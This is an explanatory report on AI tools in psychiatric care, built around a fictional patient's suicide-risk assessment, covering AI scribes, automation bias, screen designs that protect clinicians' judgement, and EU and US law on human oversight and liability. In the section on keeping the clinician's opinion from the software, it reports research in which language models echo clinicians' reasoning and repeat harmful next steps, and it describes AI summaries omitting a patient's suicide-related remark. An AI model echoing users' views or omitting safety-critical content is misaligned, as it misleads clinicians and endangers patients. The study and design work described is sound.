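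A fuller note does not guarantee better care, however. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*, 5,076 of the 20,302 notes came from AI scribes. Those notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but the clinicians who used scribes were less likely to diagnose or address depression. The researchers did not assign scribes at random, so these clinicians may have differed in other ways. Some of the extra symptoms may also have been too mild to treat. Still, the result does not support the hope that recording more symptoms leads clinicians to treat more patients.

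Correll suggests that if a patient reports no trauma or substance use at intake, the clinician "may not want to go there". This would save time, but it is risky where suicide is concerned, because patients often hide what they are ashamed of, and some will tell a person what they did not tell an avatar. Letting patients correct the summary is a good idea, but although Denise might restore her missing remark, she might also be relieved to find it gone.

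### Safeguards for text

The first remedy is to make the draft easy to check. Roth and Ayers want developers to label each part of a note as transcribed or inferred, and to record the basis for every inference. Each sentence of the history could link to the matching passage in the transcript. If Denise's nurse clicked on "Denies suicidal intent", she would read the whole remark, including the half the summary left out.

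Links work only for statements that are in the draft. If the summary had left out Denise's answer, the nurse would have had nothing to click. To catch such omissions, a clinic could have software search the transcript for any mention of death, self-harm or hopelessness and show those passages word for word beside the summary. The search could miss a very indirect remark, but it would not depend on what the model included in the summary.

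Neither measure helps if the subject never came up. Schmidgall and colleagues propose a checklist that stops an AI interview from ending until the software has asked the required safety questions. The Brightside results support this, because many patients with a suicide plan gave no hint of it until they filled in the questionnaire. The note should give the exact question and answer, since "denies" could describe a firm no, a shrug or a question that nobody asked. A patient can still lie, so the clinician should ask again even if the patient answered "no" to the software.

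Roth and Ayers also advise clinicians to write down what they saw, and their own first impression, before reading the draft. They want developers to leave mental status fields blank when the recording can't support an entry, and to let clinics reserve the assessment for the clinician. These suggestions are based on the two psychiatrists' reasoning and have not been validated. Following them would also use some of the time the software saves. A clinic could limit the extra work by letting the software draft the history and requiring the clinician to write only the judgement about risk.

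That would require more than the confirmation step that *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) recommends for important content in a draft. The article presents its authors' own product. A clinician can confirm a "low" rating with one click. To explain in her own words why Denise is at low risk, the nurse would need to know whether Denise still thinks about dying and whether she has pills at home. The summary includes neither, so she would have to ask.

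## Screen and workflow designs that protect independent judgement

A nurse who has to explain in her own words why Denise is at low risk must think about that risk before she signs. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes the person reason. Clinicians already used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Software designers can create similar steps by changing when an output appears, what appears beside it and what the clinician has to write. Most tests of these designs used members of the public or written cases, so they are better evidence of how people respond to a screen than of whether patients are safer.

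### Judgement before advice

The simplest design hides the software's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement. This is meant to prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record of what the clinician thought beforehand.

In an early test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. In some conditions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three others, participants saw the suggestion only after they had answered, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button, depending on the condition.

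| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did far better on the pictures the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. From the figures, the forcing steps appear to have lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than a 30-second wait.

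Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to perform worse when the advice was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more. A hospital that chooses the screen its clinicians prefer could therefore pick the least protective one. People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from the forcing steps on the full task, so the steps may help a tired psychiatrist less.

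People can also easily abandon a correct first judgement when an AI contradicts it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and rated defendants' probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In that third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But the first group then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, and only 43.2% gave the right answer. The equivalent figure for the second group was 34.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern.

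In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict, and more than 40% of each group settled on "medium". A psychiatrist who thinks Denise is at low risk and sees a high score might likewise write "moderate", a rating that neither his assessment nor the score supports. The screen could discourage this by keeping his first judgement visible beside the score and including a field for the fact that made him change it.

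Later evidence from physicians complicates the case for having clinicians judge before they see the AI's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of 70 clinicians described earlier, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who gave their own first. But those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who judged first, the AI's opinion improved this part of the answer in 52 cases and made it worse in 12.

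These results are compatible because Agudo and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while the AI in the physicians' trial outscored unaided clinicians by a wide margin. Anything that made clinicians in that trial keep their own answers was therefore likely to lower their scores. Judging first is most valuable when the clinician has good information that the software lacks. Denise's psychiatrist, who knows about the text message and the dog, is in that position. Judging first also adds little burden with a model like the one in Bentley's study, which can't calculate anything until a clinician has interviewed the patient and recorded the answers.

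Clinicians took slightly longer when they went first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute and a half is reasonable before a decision about detention but too long before every repeat prescription. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue, which is another reason to reserve them for important decisions.

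A clinician's first judgement may become less independent over years of using an AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images of tissue with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of image. In their first experiment, people with the AI misclassified 2.2 of ten such images, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In a later experiment, participants who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the advice stopped. Similarly, a psychiatrist who has read the same model's scores for three years might record a first judgement that matches the model's score before seeing it.

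### Keeping the clinician's opinion from the software

A clinician's opinion can also influence a language model's answers. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently, even when the clinician had already pasted in an answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A clinician may feel reassured to see the same three diagnoses come back, although the software has mostly repeated them.

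*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed each case first without a clinician's reasoning, then with it. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning that contained the correct diagnosis raised the figure by 20.4 points, but some of that gain came from models repeating the clinician's list.

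The misleading notes also included harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%. When Lopez and colleagues told three newer models that the clinician was unsure, the models' accuracy also recovered.

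A simpler precaution is to run the software on the case before anyone types in an opinion, and then lock its answer. The psychiatrist would record their own view before seeing that answer. If they typed "probably low risk, wants to go home" and then asked for a second opinion, the model's agreement would be weak evidence that they were right, because their comment could have influenced it. A conventional risk score calculated from coded records can't be influenced this way unless the psychiatrist's earlier ratings are among the inputs.

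### Confidence signals

Another approach is to show clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite research in which such signals helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance. But in one condition of their study, Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was low, and this worked no better than an explanation alone.

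A confidence percentage may be hard to act on during a busy shift. A designer could use a traffic light instead, with green for advice that is probably right and red for advice that needs checking.

A light that marks the AI tool's advice red or green can itself be wrong. Suppose the tool gives wrong advice in 10 of every 100 cases, and a clinician without the light catches half of those errors. Suppose also that, with the light, the clinician catches 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green discourages checking.

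| Errors marked red, out of 10 | Caught among red | Caught among green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

With these invented figures, lights that miss more than half of the errors are worse than no lights. A hospital therefore needs to test the lights as carefully as the AI's advice, and to count how many errors were shown with a green light.

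A signal can also be reliable for one condition and misleading for another. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, built a platform for testing AI-supported mental-health diagnosis and checked the probabilities its models produced. For depression, a statistical correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 12.8 percentage points to 2.8. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the gap was still 17.1 points after correction because the data included too few people with the disorder, and the model continued to underestimate its probability. A clinician who had learned to trust the depression figure would have no obvious reason to doubt the PTSD figure beside it.

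Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that uncertainty is harder to measure reliably for language models than for earlier predictive models. Language models also tend to write in the same fluent, assured style whether or not the content is true, so a clinician can't judge reliability from the tone.

The most useful information to display with a suicide-risk score may be how often patients flagged by the tool have gone on to attempt suicide. Clinicians could easily mistake a 20% risk for the model being 20% confident. The screen could show that about one in five emergency patients with this flag attempts suicide within 90 days, if local data support that figure. Agudo and colleagues describe what can happen when such information is missing. Officials in Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi software to estimate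 whether inmates will reoffend, and only about 18% of those rated high risk do so. The software does not show officials this figure, and they disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time.

### When explanations help

Showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's advice has not reliably helped them reject bad advice, though many designers hoped it would. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, a list of patient features did not protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

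An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. A pointer to a dated entry in Denise's record lets the psychiatrist open the entry and see whether the overdose was hers and whether it happened two years ago or twelve. A statement that "her history and recent stressors indicate elevated risk" gives him nothing to check, though it sounds like something a colleague might write.

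In an experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 208 members of the public to assess factual claims with an AI system's help. Everyone could open the two documents behind each of the AI's verdicts, and some also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants relied on the documents in every condition, but less often when they had an explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation seemed thin or flawed. A fluent but wrong explanation is therefore particularly dangerous, because nothing prompts the reader to check the evidence.

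People also need easy access to the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on a language model's sources only 22–28% of the time. Time also affects whether people read the evidence. In Warren's pilot sessions, which had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers limited each claim to five minutes. Clinicians in an emergency department also have limited time.

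A good explanation of a risk score lets the psychiatrist confirm that the facts behind the score are correct and notice which ones are missing, but he still can't tell from one patient whether 20% should have been 10%. The screen should therefore show the main inputs with their dates, along with what the model never receives, such as tonight's interview. It should not present the list of inputs as proof that the number is right.

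### When a tool should pass on a case

Abstention means that a tool gives no output and passes the case to a clinician. In principle, it should do so when its expected error is greater than the clinician's expected error plus the cost of the clinician's time:

expected error of tool > expected error of clinician + cost of clinician's time

The software's error rate, the clinician's error rate and the extra errors the service will accept to save the clinician's time must all be in the same units. Suppose software sorts referrals into urgent and routine. Among older patients, it gets 12 of every 100 referrals wrong, while a nurse gets 7 wrong. The service would accept 3 extra errors per 100 to free the nurse for other work. Because 12 is more than 7 + 3, the software should pass these referrals to the nurse. Among younger patients, the software gets 9 wrong and the nurse still gets 7 wrong.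 Because 9 is less than 10, the software should sort those referrals itself.

With decision support, a clinician sees every case anyway, so the left-hand side of the comparison should be the error of a clinician who has the tool's output on the screen. The cost of time then includes only the extra time the clinician needs without that output.

Rare outcomes make a simple count of errors misleading. At the 0.12% base rate from Bentley's study, 12 of 10,000 outpatients will attempt suicide within 90 days. A worthless tool that rates everyone as low risk makes only 12 errors, while a clinician with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes 505.

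| | Missed attempts | Needless flags | Total errors | Harm if a miss counts as 100 needless flags | Harm if a miss counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rates everyone low | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Clinician assesses everyone | 6 | 499 | 505 | 1,099 | 6,499 |

If all errors counted equally, the worthless tool would never hand a case to the clinician. If one missed attempt does as much harm as 100 needless flags, the clinician's assessments would prevent harm equal to only 101 needless flags across 10,000 patients. Each assessment would then be worthwhile only if the burden on the clinician's time was no more than about a hundredth of the harm of a needless flag. If a missed attempt does as much harm as 1,000 needless flags, the harm prevented rises to about half a needless flag per patient, and many more assessments become worthwhile. Whoever writes the abstention rule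 has to choose this ratio, which is the same kind of value judgement as choosing a threshold for treatment.

Developers also need to know how often the tool fails on patients like the one in front of the clinician. If a hospital had records of 500 similar emergency patients, about 12 would have attempted suicide. A model that missed six of those 12 could have a true miss rate from about 21% to 79%. The clinician's own error rate is usually just as uncertain. A tool can more easily abstain for a visible reason, such as an almost empty record or a patient younger than anyone in the training data.

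*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with an AI that withheld some predictions likely to do harm. Withholding these predictions reduced the overall damage from automation bias, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, then added some deliberate mistakes. A real tool would not have the true diagnoses and might choose less well.

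Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. With suicide risk, that would be a dangerous mistake, because a tool should abstain when it has too little information. A screen that shows "No estimate: too few records. This does not mean low risk" would remove the ambiguity, but a hospital should still check that clinicians assess these patients as thoroughly as others.

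### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Many systems let a clinician accept an output with one click but ask for a reason to override it. This can work when the software is usually right. Cenacchi and colleagues cite a system in which clinicians had to justify exceptions briefly, and inappropriate prescribing fell. But most flags for suicide risk are false alarms, so requiring a reason to override them pushes clinicians towards accepting false alarms.

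SimClinician shows how strongly screen design could push clinicians to accept an AI's rating, although a simulation can prove little about real clinicians. Cenacchi and colleagues generated 480,000 simulated decisions from 276 recorded clinical interviews. A short program stood in for the psychologists. It accepted the AI's severity rating, moved it up or down, or deferred the decision, with odds that the researchers had set. Accepting took one click, and requiring an extra confirmation to override raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

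Cenacchi and colleagues present the rise in acceptance as a gain in reliability. However, the rise follows from a rule in the program, which converts an override into an acceptance if the override's probability is below a set level representing the extra effort. The result also doesn't separate correct ratings from wrong ones, and accepting more wrong ratings means more over-reliance. Cenacchi and colleagues call the added time negligible because 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, but a human psychologist could not read the prompt in that time.

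Simulation is still a sensible first stage. The platform operates the same buttons clinicians would use, so it can find broken controls and check that the log keeps the original output, the action and the final rating. The simulation also exposed the poor PTSD probabilities before they could mislead anyone. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend following simulation with a small pilot in which real clinicians' choices replace the assumed odds. A hospital could use the pilot to compare three versions of the screen, in which clinicians give no reasons, give reasons only when they override the AI, or give reasons whether they accept or override it.

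A good argument for the third version is that if agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort, the clinician can't save time by choosing one over the other. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the steps that have reduced over-reliance, but warns that too much friction can increase mental workload and worsen performance. Clinicians may also start pasting in "agree with score". It would be better to ask for one fact from the interview that supports the decision, because the clinician can't get that from the score alone.

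### A second clinician before detention

RisCanvi has an unusual safeguard that requires a second person to validate any change an official wants to make to the software's rating. This may catch careless changes, but it also makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, and it does not catch wrong ratings that the official accepts.

Agudo and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which a person judges first, the AI warns of possible mistakes, and a third party resolves any disagreement. That would help when Denise's psychiatrist and the software disagree, but if both wrongly favoured detention, nobody else would look at the case. For decisions that take away a patient's liberty, a second clinician should therefore see every patient whom the first wants to detain, whatever the software's score.

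The benefit of a second opinion depends on its independence. Suppose each psychiatrist would detain 20% of the patients who don't need it and 80% of those who do. If their errors are independent and both must agree, the hospital detains only 4% of the patients who don't need it, but also only 64% of those who do. If the second psychiatrist sees the AI score and the first one's conclusion beforehand, their errors will overlap and the figures will move back towards 20% and 80%. If the second psychiatrist just countersigns the first one's note, the figures could be almost the same as for one psychiatrist alone.

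The fall from 80% to 64% is a serious drawback. A hospital that adopts this rule needs a safe alternative for patients the psychiatrists disagree about, such as a voluntary bed, a longer stay in the emergency department if the patient agrees, or a third opinion.

### Denise's assessment with these designs

The workflow has to protect the psychiatrist's judgement before he arrives. The alert in Denise's chart can still recommend a suicide risk assessment, but it should not display a probability, and the emergency physician should not give him one when she calls. Otherwise, he will have a number to anchor on before he has opened the chart.

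The facts in the record should stay visible. The clinician needs to know about the overdose before he talks to Denise, and hiding it to protect his independent judgement would be dangerous. The software withholds only its estimate and any summary of her risk.

After talking to Denise and her sister, the clinician records how likely he thinks a suicide attempt is, what he would do tonight and the facts that matter most. He writes that Denise gave away her dog and sent what looked like a goodbye, and that her sister has removed the tablets from the flat and will stay with her. He would send Denise home with a safety plan and an appointment for the next day.

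Only then does the screen show a 90-day risk of 20%. Next to that figure, it shows the dates of the main entries behind the score, how often flagged patients at this hospital later make an attempt, and a note that the model did not receive the text message or tonight's interview. If her record had been nearly empty, he would have seen a statement that there was no estimate and that this did not mean low risk.

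Seeing the score might prompt the clinician to ask Denise about the overdose again. If he still wants to discharge her, he adds a sentence explaining why the plan is adequate for someone with her history. If he now wants to detain her, he records on the form what changed his mind. He can't just write "high score". The reason has to be about Denise herself, such as her now admitting that she still has tablets hidden at home.

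A second psychiatrist would then assess Denise without seeing the score or the first psychiatrist's conclusion. This second assessment is meant to spare her an unnecessary night in hospital, but many hospitals have only one psychiatrist on duty at midnight, so it may have to be done by video. If nobody else is available before morning, she could spend the night waiting in the emergency department.

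## What the law requires and who is liable

In England, detention under the Mental Health Act usually requires recommendations from two doctors. Laws on AI rarely require more than one person, and they differ on what that person must do. The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to appoint competent people to oversee some psychiatric software, but not before December 2027. One test in American device law is whether a clinician could check the basis of a recommendation. If a patient comes to harm, negligence law helps determine who pays, and courts developed most of that law in cases that didn't involve software.

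### What an overseer must be able to do

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them do five things.

| The overseer must be able to | In Denise's case |
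|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that the model reads coded records and never receives the text message |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice that he started from "high risk" because the screen did |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read 20% as a rate among similar patients |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Discharge her despite the score |
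| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switch off a model that has started giving everyone the same score |

The psychiatrist needs all of these abilities. But Article 14 requires only that he have them, "as appropriate and proportionate", and not that he use them for each patient. A developer could comply even if the psychiatrist signed every output without reading it.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. Enforcement is also difficult because a regulator can't easily tell whether a clinician is "aware" of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial still followed wrong advice.

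The Act sets a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require a second person to confirm a suicide-risk score, even when the score could contribute to someone's detention.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to assign oversight of an AI system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A psychiatrist alone at midnight with six patients waiting arguably lacks that support, though the article sets no minimum for time or staffing. The hospital must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must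 stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That covers a 90-day prediction, but a lawsuit may begin much later. If the hospital has deleted the logs by then, it might be unable to show what the psychiatrist saw.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) write in *The EU AI Act* that breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

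### Which psychiatric tools count, and from when

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, through product law, applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent assessor called a notified body must approve the device. Whether approval is needed depends on the device's class, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025). Most software in the lowest class, Class I, doesn't need it and so isn't high-risk by this route. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher and so counts as high-risk. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) say that device law clearly covers tools that predict relapse, support a diagnosis or recommend treatment.

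The second route is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to a mental-health crisis service. In both examples, the software is assumed to make no clinical assessment or diagnosis. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft applies both routes at once if a triage tool is also a medical device.

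In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, so as of December 2026 no hospital has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. Many articles still give the old start date of August 2026.

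| Tool | Probable status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department triage software | High-risk through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Mental-health crisis triage chatbot | High-risk through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Commercial suicide-risk score or antidepressant recommender | High-risk as a medical device, if Class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 |
| Suicide-risk model that a hospital builds for its own use | Probably not high-risk as a device | None, unless it falls under Annex III |
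| Scribe that only drafts notes | Probably not high-risk | None |

The fourth row matters because health services often build their own suicide models, as GGzE in the Netherlands has tried to do. When a hospital makes and uses software in-house under the exemption in device law, no notified body assesses it, so the first route does not apply. This software may most need outside scrutiny, since small local datasets make its accuracy hard to establish.

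Outreach lists are harder to classify. The draft excludes software that identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude anyone. A European version of REACH VET would use its ranking to choose whom to call, which looks like prioritising.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system introduced before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private clinic that installs a suicide-risk score in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet the new requirements.

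The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Hospitals had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they need only take measures to support its development.

The 2028 date may not last either. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would remove medical devices from most of the AI Act and regulate them mainly under device law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the wider reform of device law. The reform has not become law. If this part of the proposal passes, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to most suicide-risk scores.

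### When a score counts as the decision

European patients already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as detention plainly does. Such a decision can be based on health data only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case.

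The Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected an argument similar to the one a hospital would normally make, that Article 22 doesn't apply because its psychiatrist makes the decision. The court ruled in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked for details, SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision.

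The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

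It is not settled how far this reasoning extends to hospitals. A hospital that runs its own model both produces the score and makes the decision, so the gap is smaller. But the Court considered how people used the score, not just who had the formal power to decide, and the same question applies to psychiatrists. The Catalan prison officials described earlier disagreed with their software 3.2% of the time. A separate directive covers data in prisons, but if a hospital's psychiatrists followed its score that consistently, the hospital might struggle to argue that they were really deciding.

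If psychiatrists often agree with the model, that doesn't prove they are deferring to it, because both might be right. A hospital would have a much better defence if its psychiatrists had recorded their own judgements before seeing the model's score.

If a court treated Denise's score as the decision, her consent could hardly make that decision lawful. Consent under the GDPR has to be free, and she could not freely agree to an automated decision about whether to hold her against her will. The hospital would need a specific law that allowed such automated decisions.

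### The American test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
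4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Simple tools meet the fourth condition more easily. A psychiatrist could check the 11 facts behind an OxSATS estimate in a few minutes, but could not retrace a calculation with hundreds of predictors. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was tested on and which patient information is missing. Denise's psychiatrist would especially benefit from knowing what information is missing.

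The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance still treats critical, time-sensitive decisions differently, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A score that an emergency physician uses for an urgent decision would therefore be less likely to qualify than a monthly outreach list.

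How heavily people depend on software matters in both American device law and the SCHUFA judgment. The FDA assesses this by considering what the developer intends and what the software shows, while the Court of Justice considered what the lender did with the score. A developer could satisfy the American condition with a clear explanation that busy clinicians never open. Even when clinicians do read explanations, this has not reliably helped them reject bad advice.

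### State laws on AI in therapy

Several states have passed stricter rules for mental health. Illinois, for example, enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the act, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and supplementary tasks such as keeping records, but they remain fully responsible for its output. If they record or transcribe a session with AI, the client must consent in writing. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions and mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

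The ban on detecting mental states could apply to some risk tools, particularly software that infers distress from a voice or a conversation. But the act's definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers and counsellors, not physicians, so Denise's psychiatrist could use software that the hospital's psychologist could not.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 (2025) limits mental-health providers to administrative uses of AI and requires them to check the accuracy of what it produces. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 (2025) is more permissive, allowing clinicians to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the resulting records and tell patients they are using it. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI systems from implying that they hold a health-care licence.

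The Illinois, Nevada and Texas laws depend heavily on review by a professional, but none sets a minimum standard for how well reviewers must catch errors. A therapist in Illinois who approves a plan after a ten-second glance may have broken professional rules, but the record would still contain the approval that the act requires.

### Utah's pilots

Utah is testing less frequent review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company, with safeguards. One agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the renewals cover nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

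The same article describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which AI from Nolla Health issues *new* prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

Legion Health's pilot, the one designed for psychiatric medicines, would renew antidepressants and similar drugs but had not started by 2 December. In its first stage, clinicians would review 250 cases in advance. If they found no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The equivalent figure for Nolla's first 100 patients is 3%. These limits may be acceptable for acne cream but are less reassuring for psychiatric drugs, although Legion's later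 reviews should narrow the uncertainty.

Utah's approach has an advantage over the Illinois law because it makes companies produce evidence about when a clinician's approval is still necessary. It also forces them to consider who pays for mistakes no clinician saw. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI itself.

### Following wrong advice, overriding right advice

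Suppose Denise goes home and dies by suicide. To win a negligence case, her family would have to show that the psychiatrist owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of a reasonably competent psychiatrist, and that this caused her death. Neither a bad outcome nor a score that turned out to be right is enough to prove negligence.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined liability under American law for different combinations of AI recommendation and physician response. The table shows the four in which the patient is harmed.

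| AI's advice | Physician's response | Which was right | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Neither | No liability |
| Standard care | Rejects it | The AI | Liability |
| Unusual care | Follows it | Neither | Liability |
| Unusual care | Rejects it | The AI | No liability |

In each row, the result depends on whether the physician gave standard care, not on the AI's advice. A cautious physician would therefore use AI to confirm the usual treatment and ignore it when it suggests something better but unfamiliar.

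This analysis works best where standard care is clear, such as the normal dose of a drug. For a patient like Denise, one competent psychiatrist might offer discharge with a safety plan and another might want to keep her in hospital. A score could then become important evidence simply because there is little else to measure the decision against. Her family's lawyer would ask why the psychiatrist sent her home when the screen showed a 20% risk.

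National guidance can affect liability. In England, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools to decide which patients to discharge. A psychiatrist there would be following this guidance if they overrode a high score after a careful assessment, but not if they discharged a patient mainly because of a low score.

The standard can also change as software improves. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a court could reasonably expect clinicians to consider a validated AI tool. The tool would have to be established, accessible and part of normal clinical work. Few suicide-risk scores meet those conditions yet. Once one does, a clinician who ignores it could be negligent, though considering a score does not mean having to follow it.

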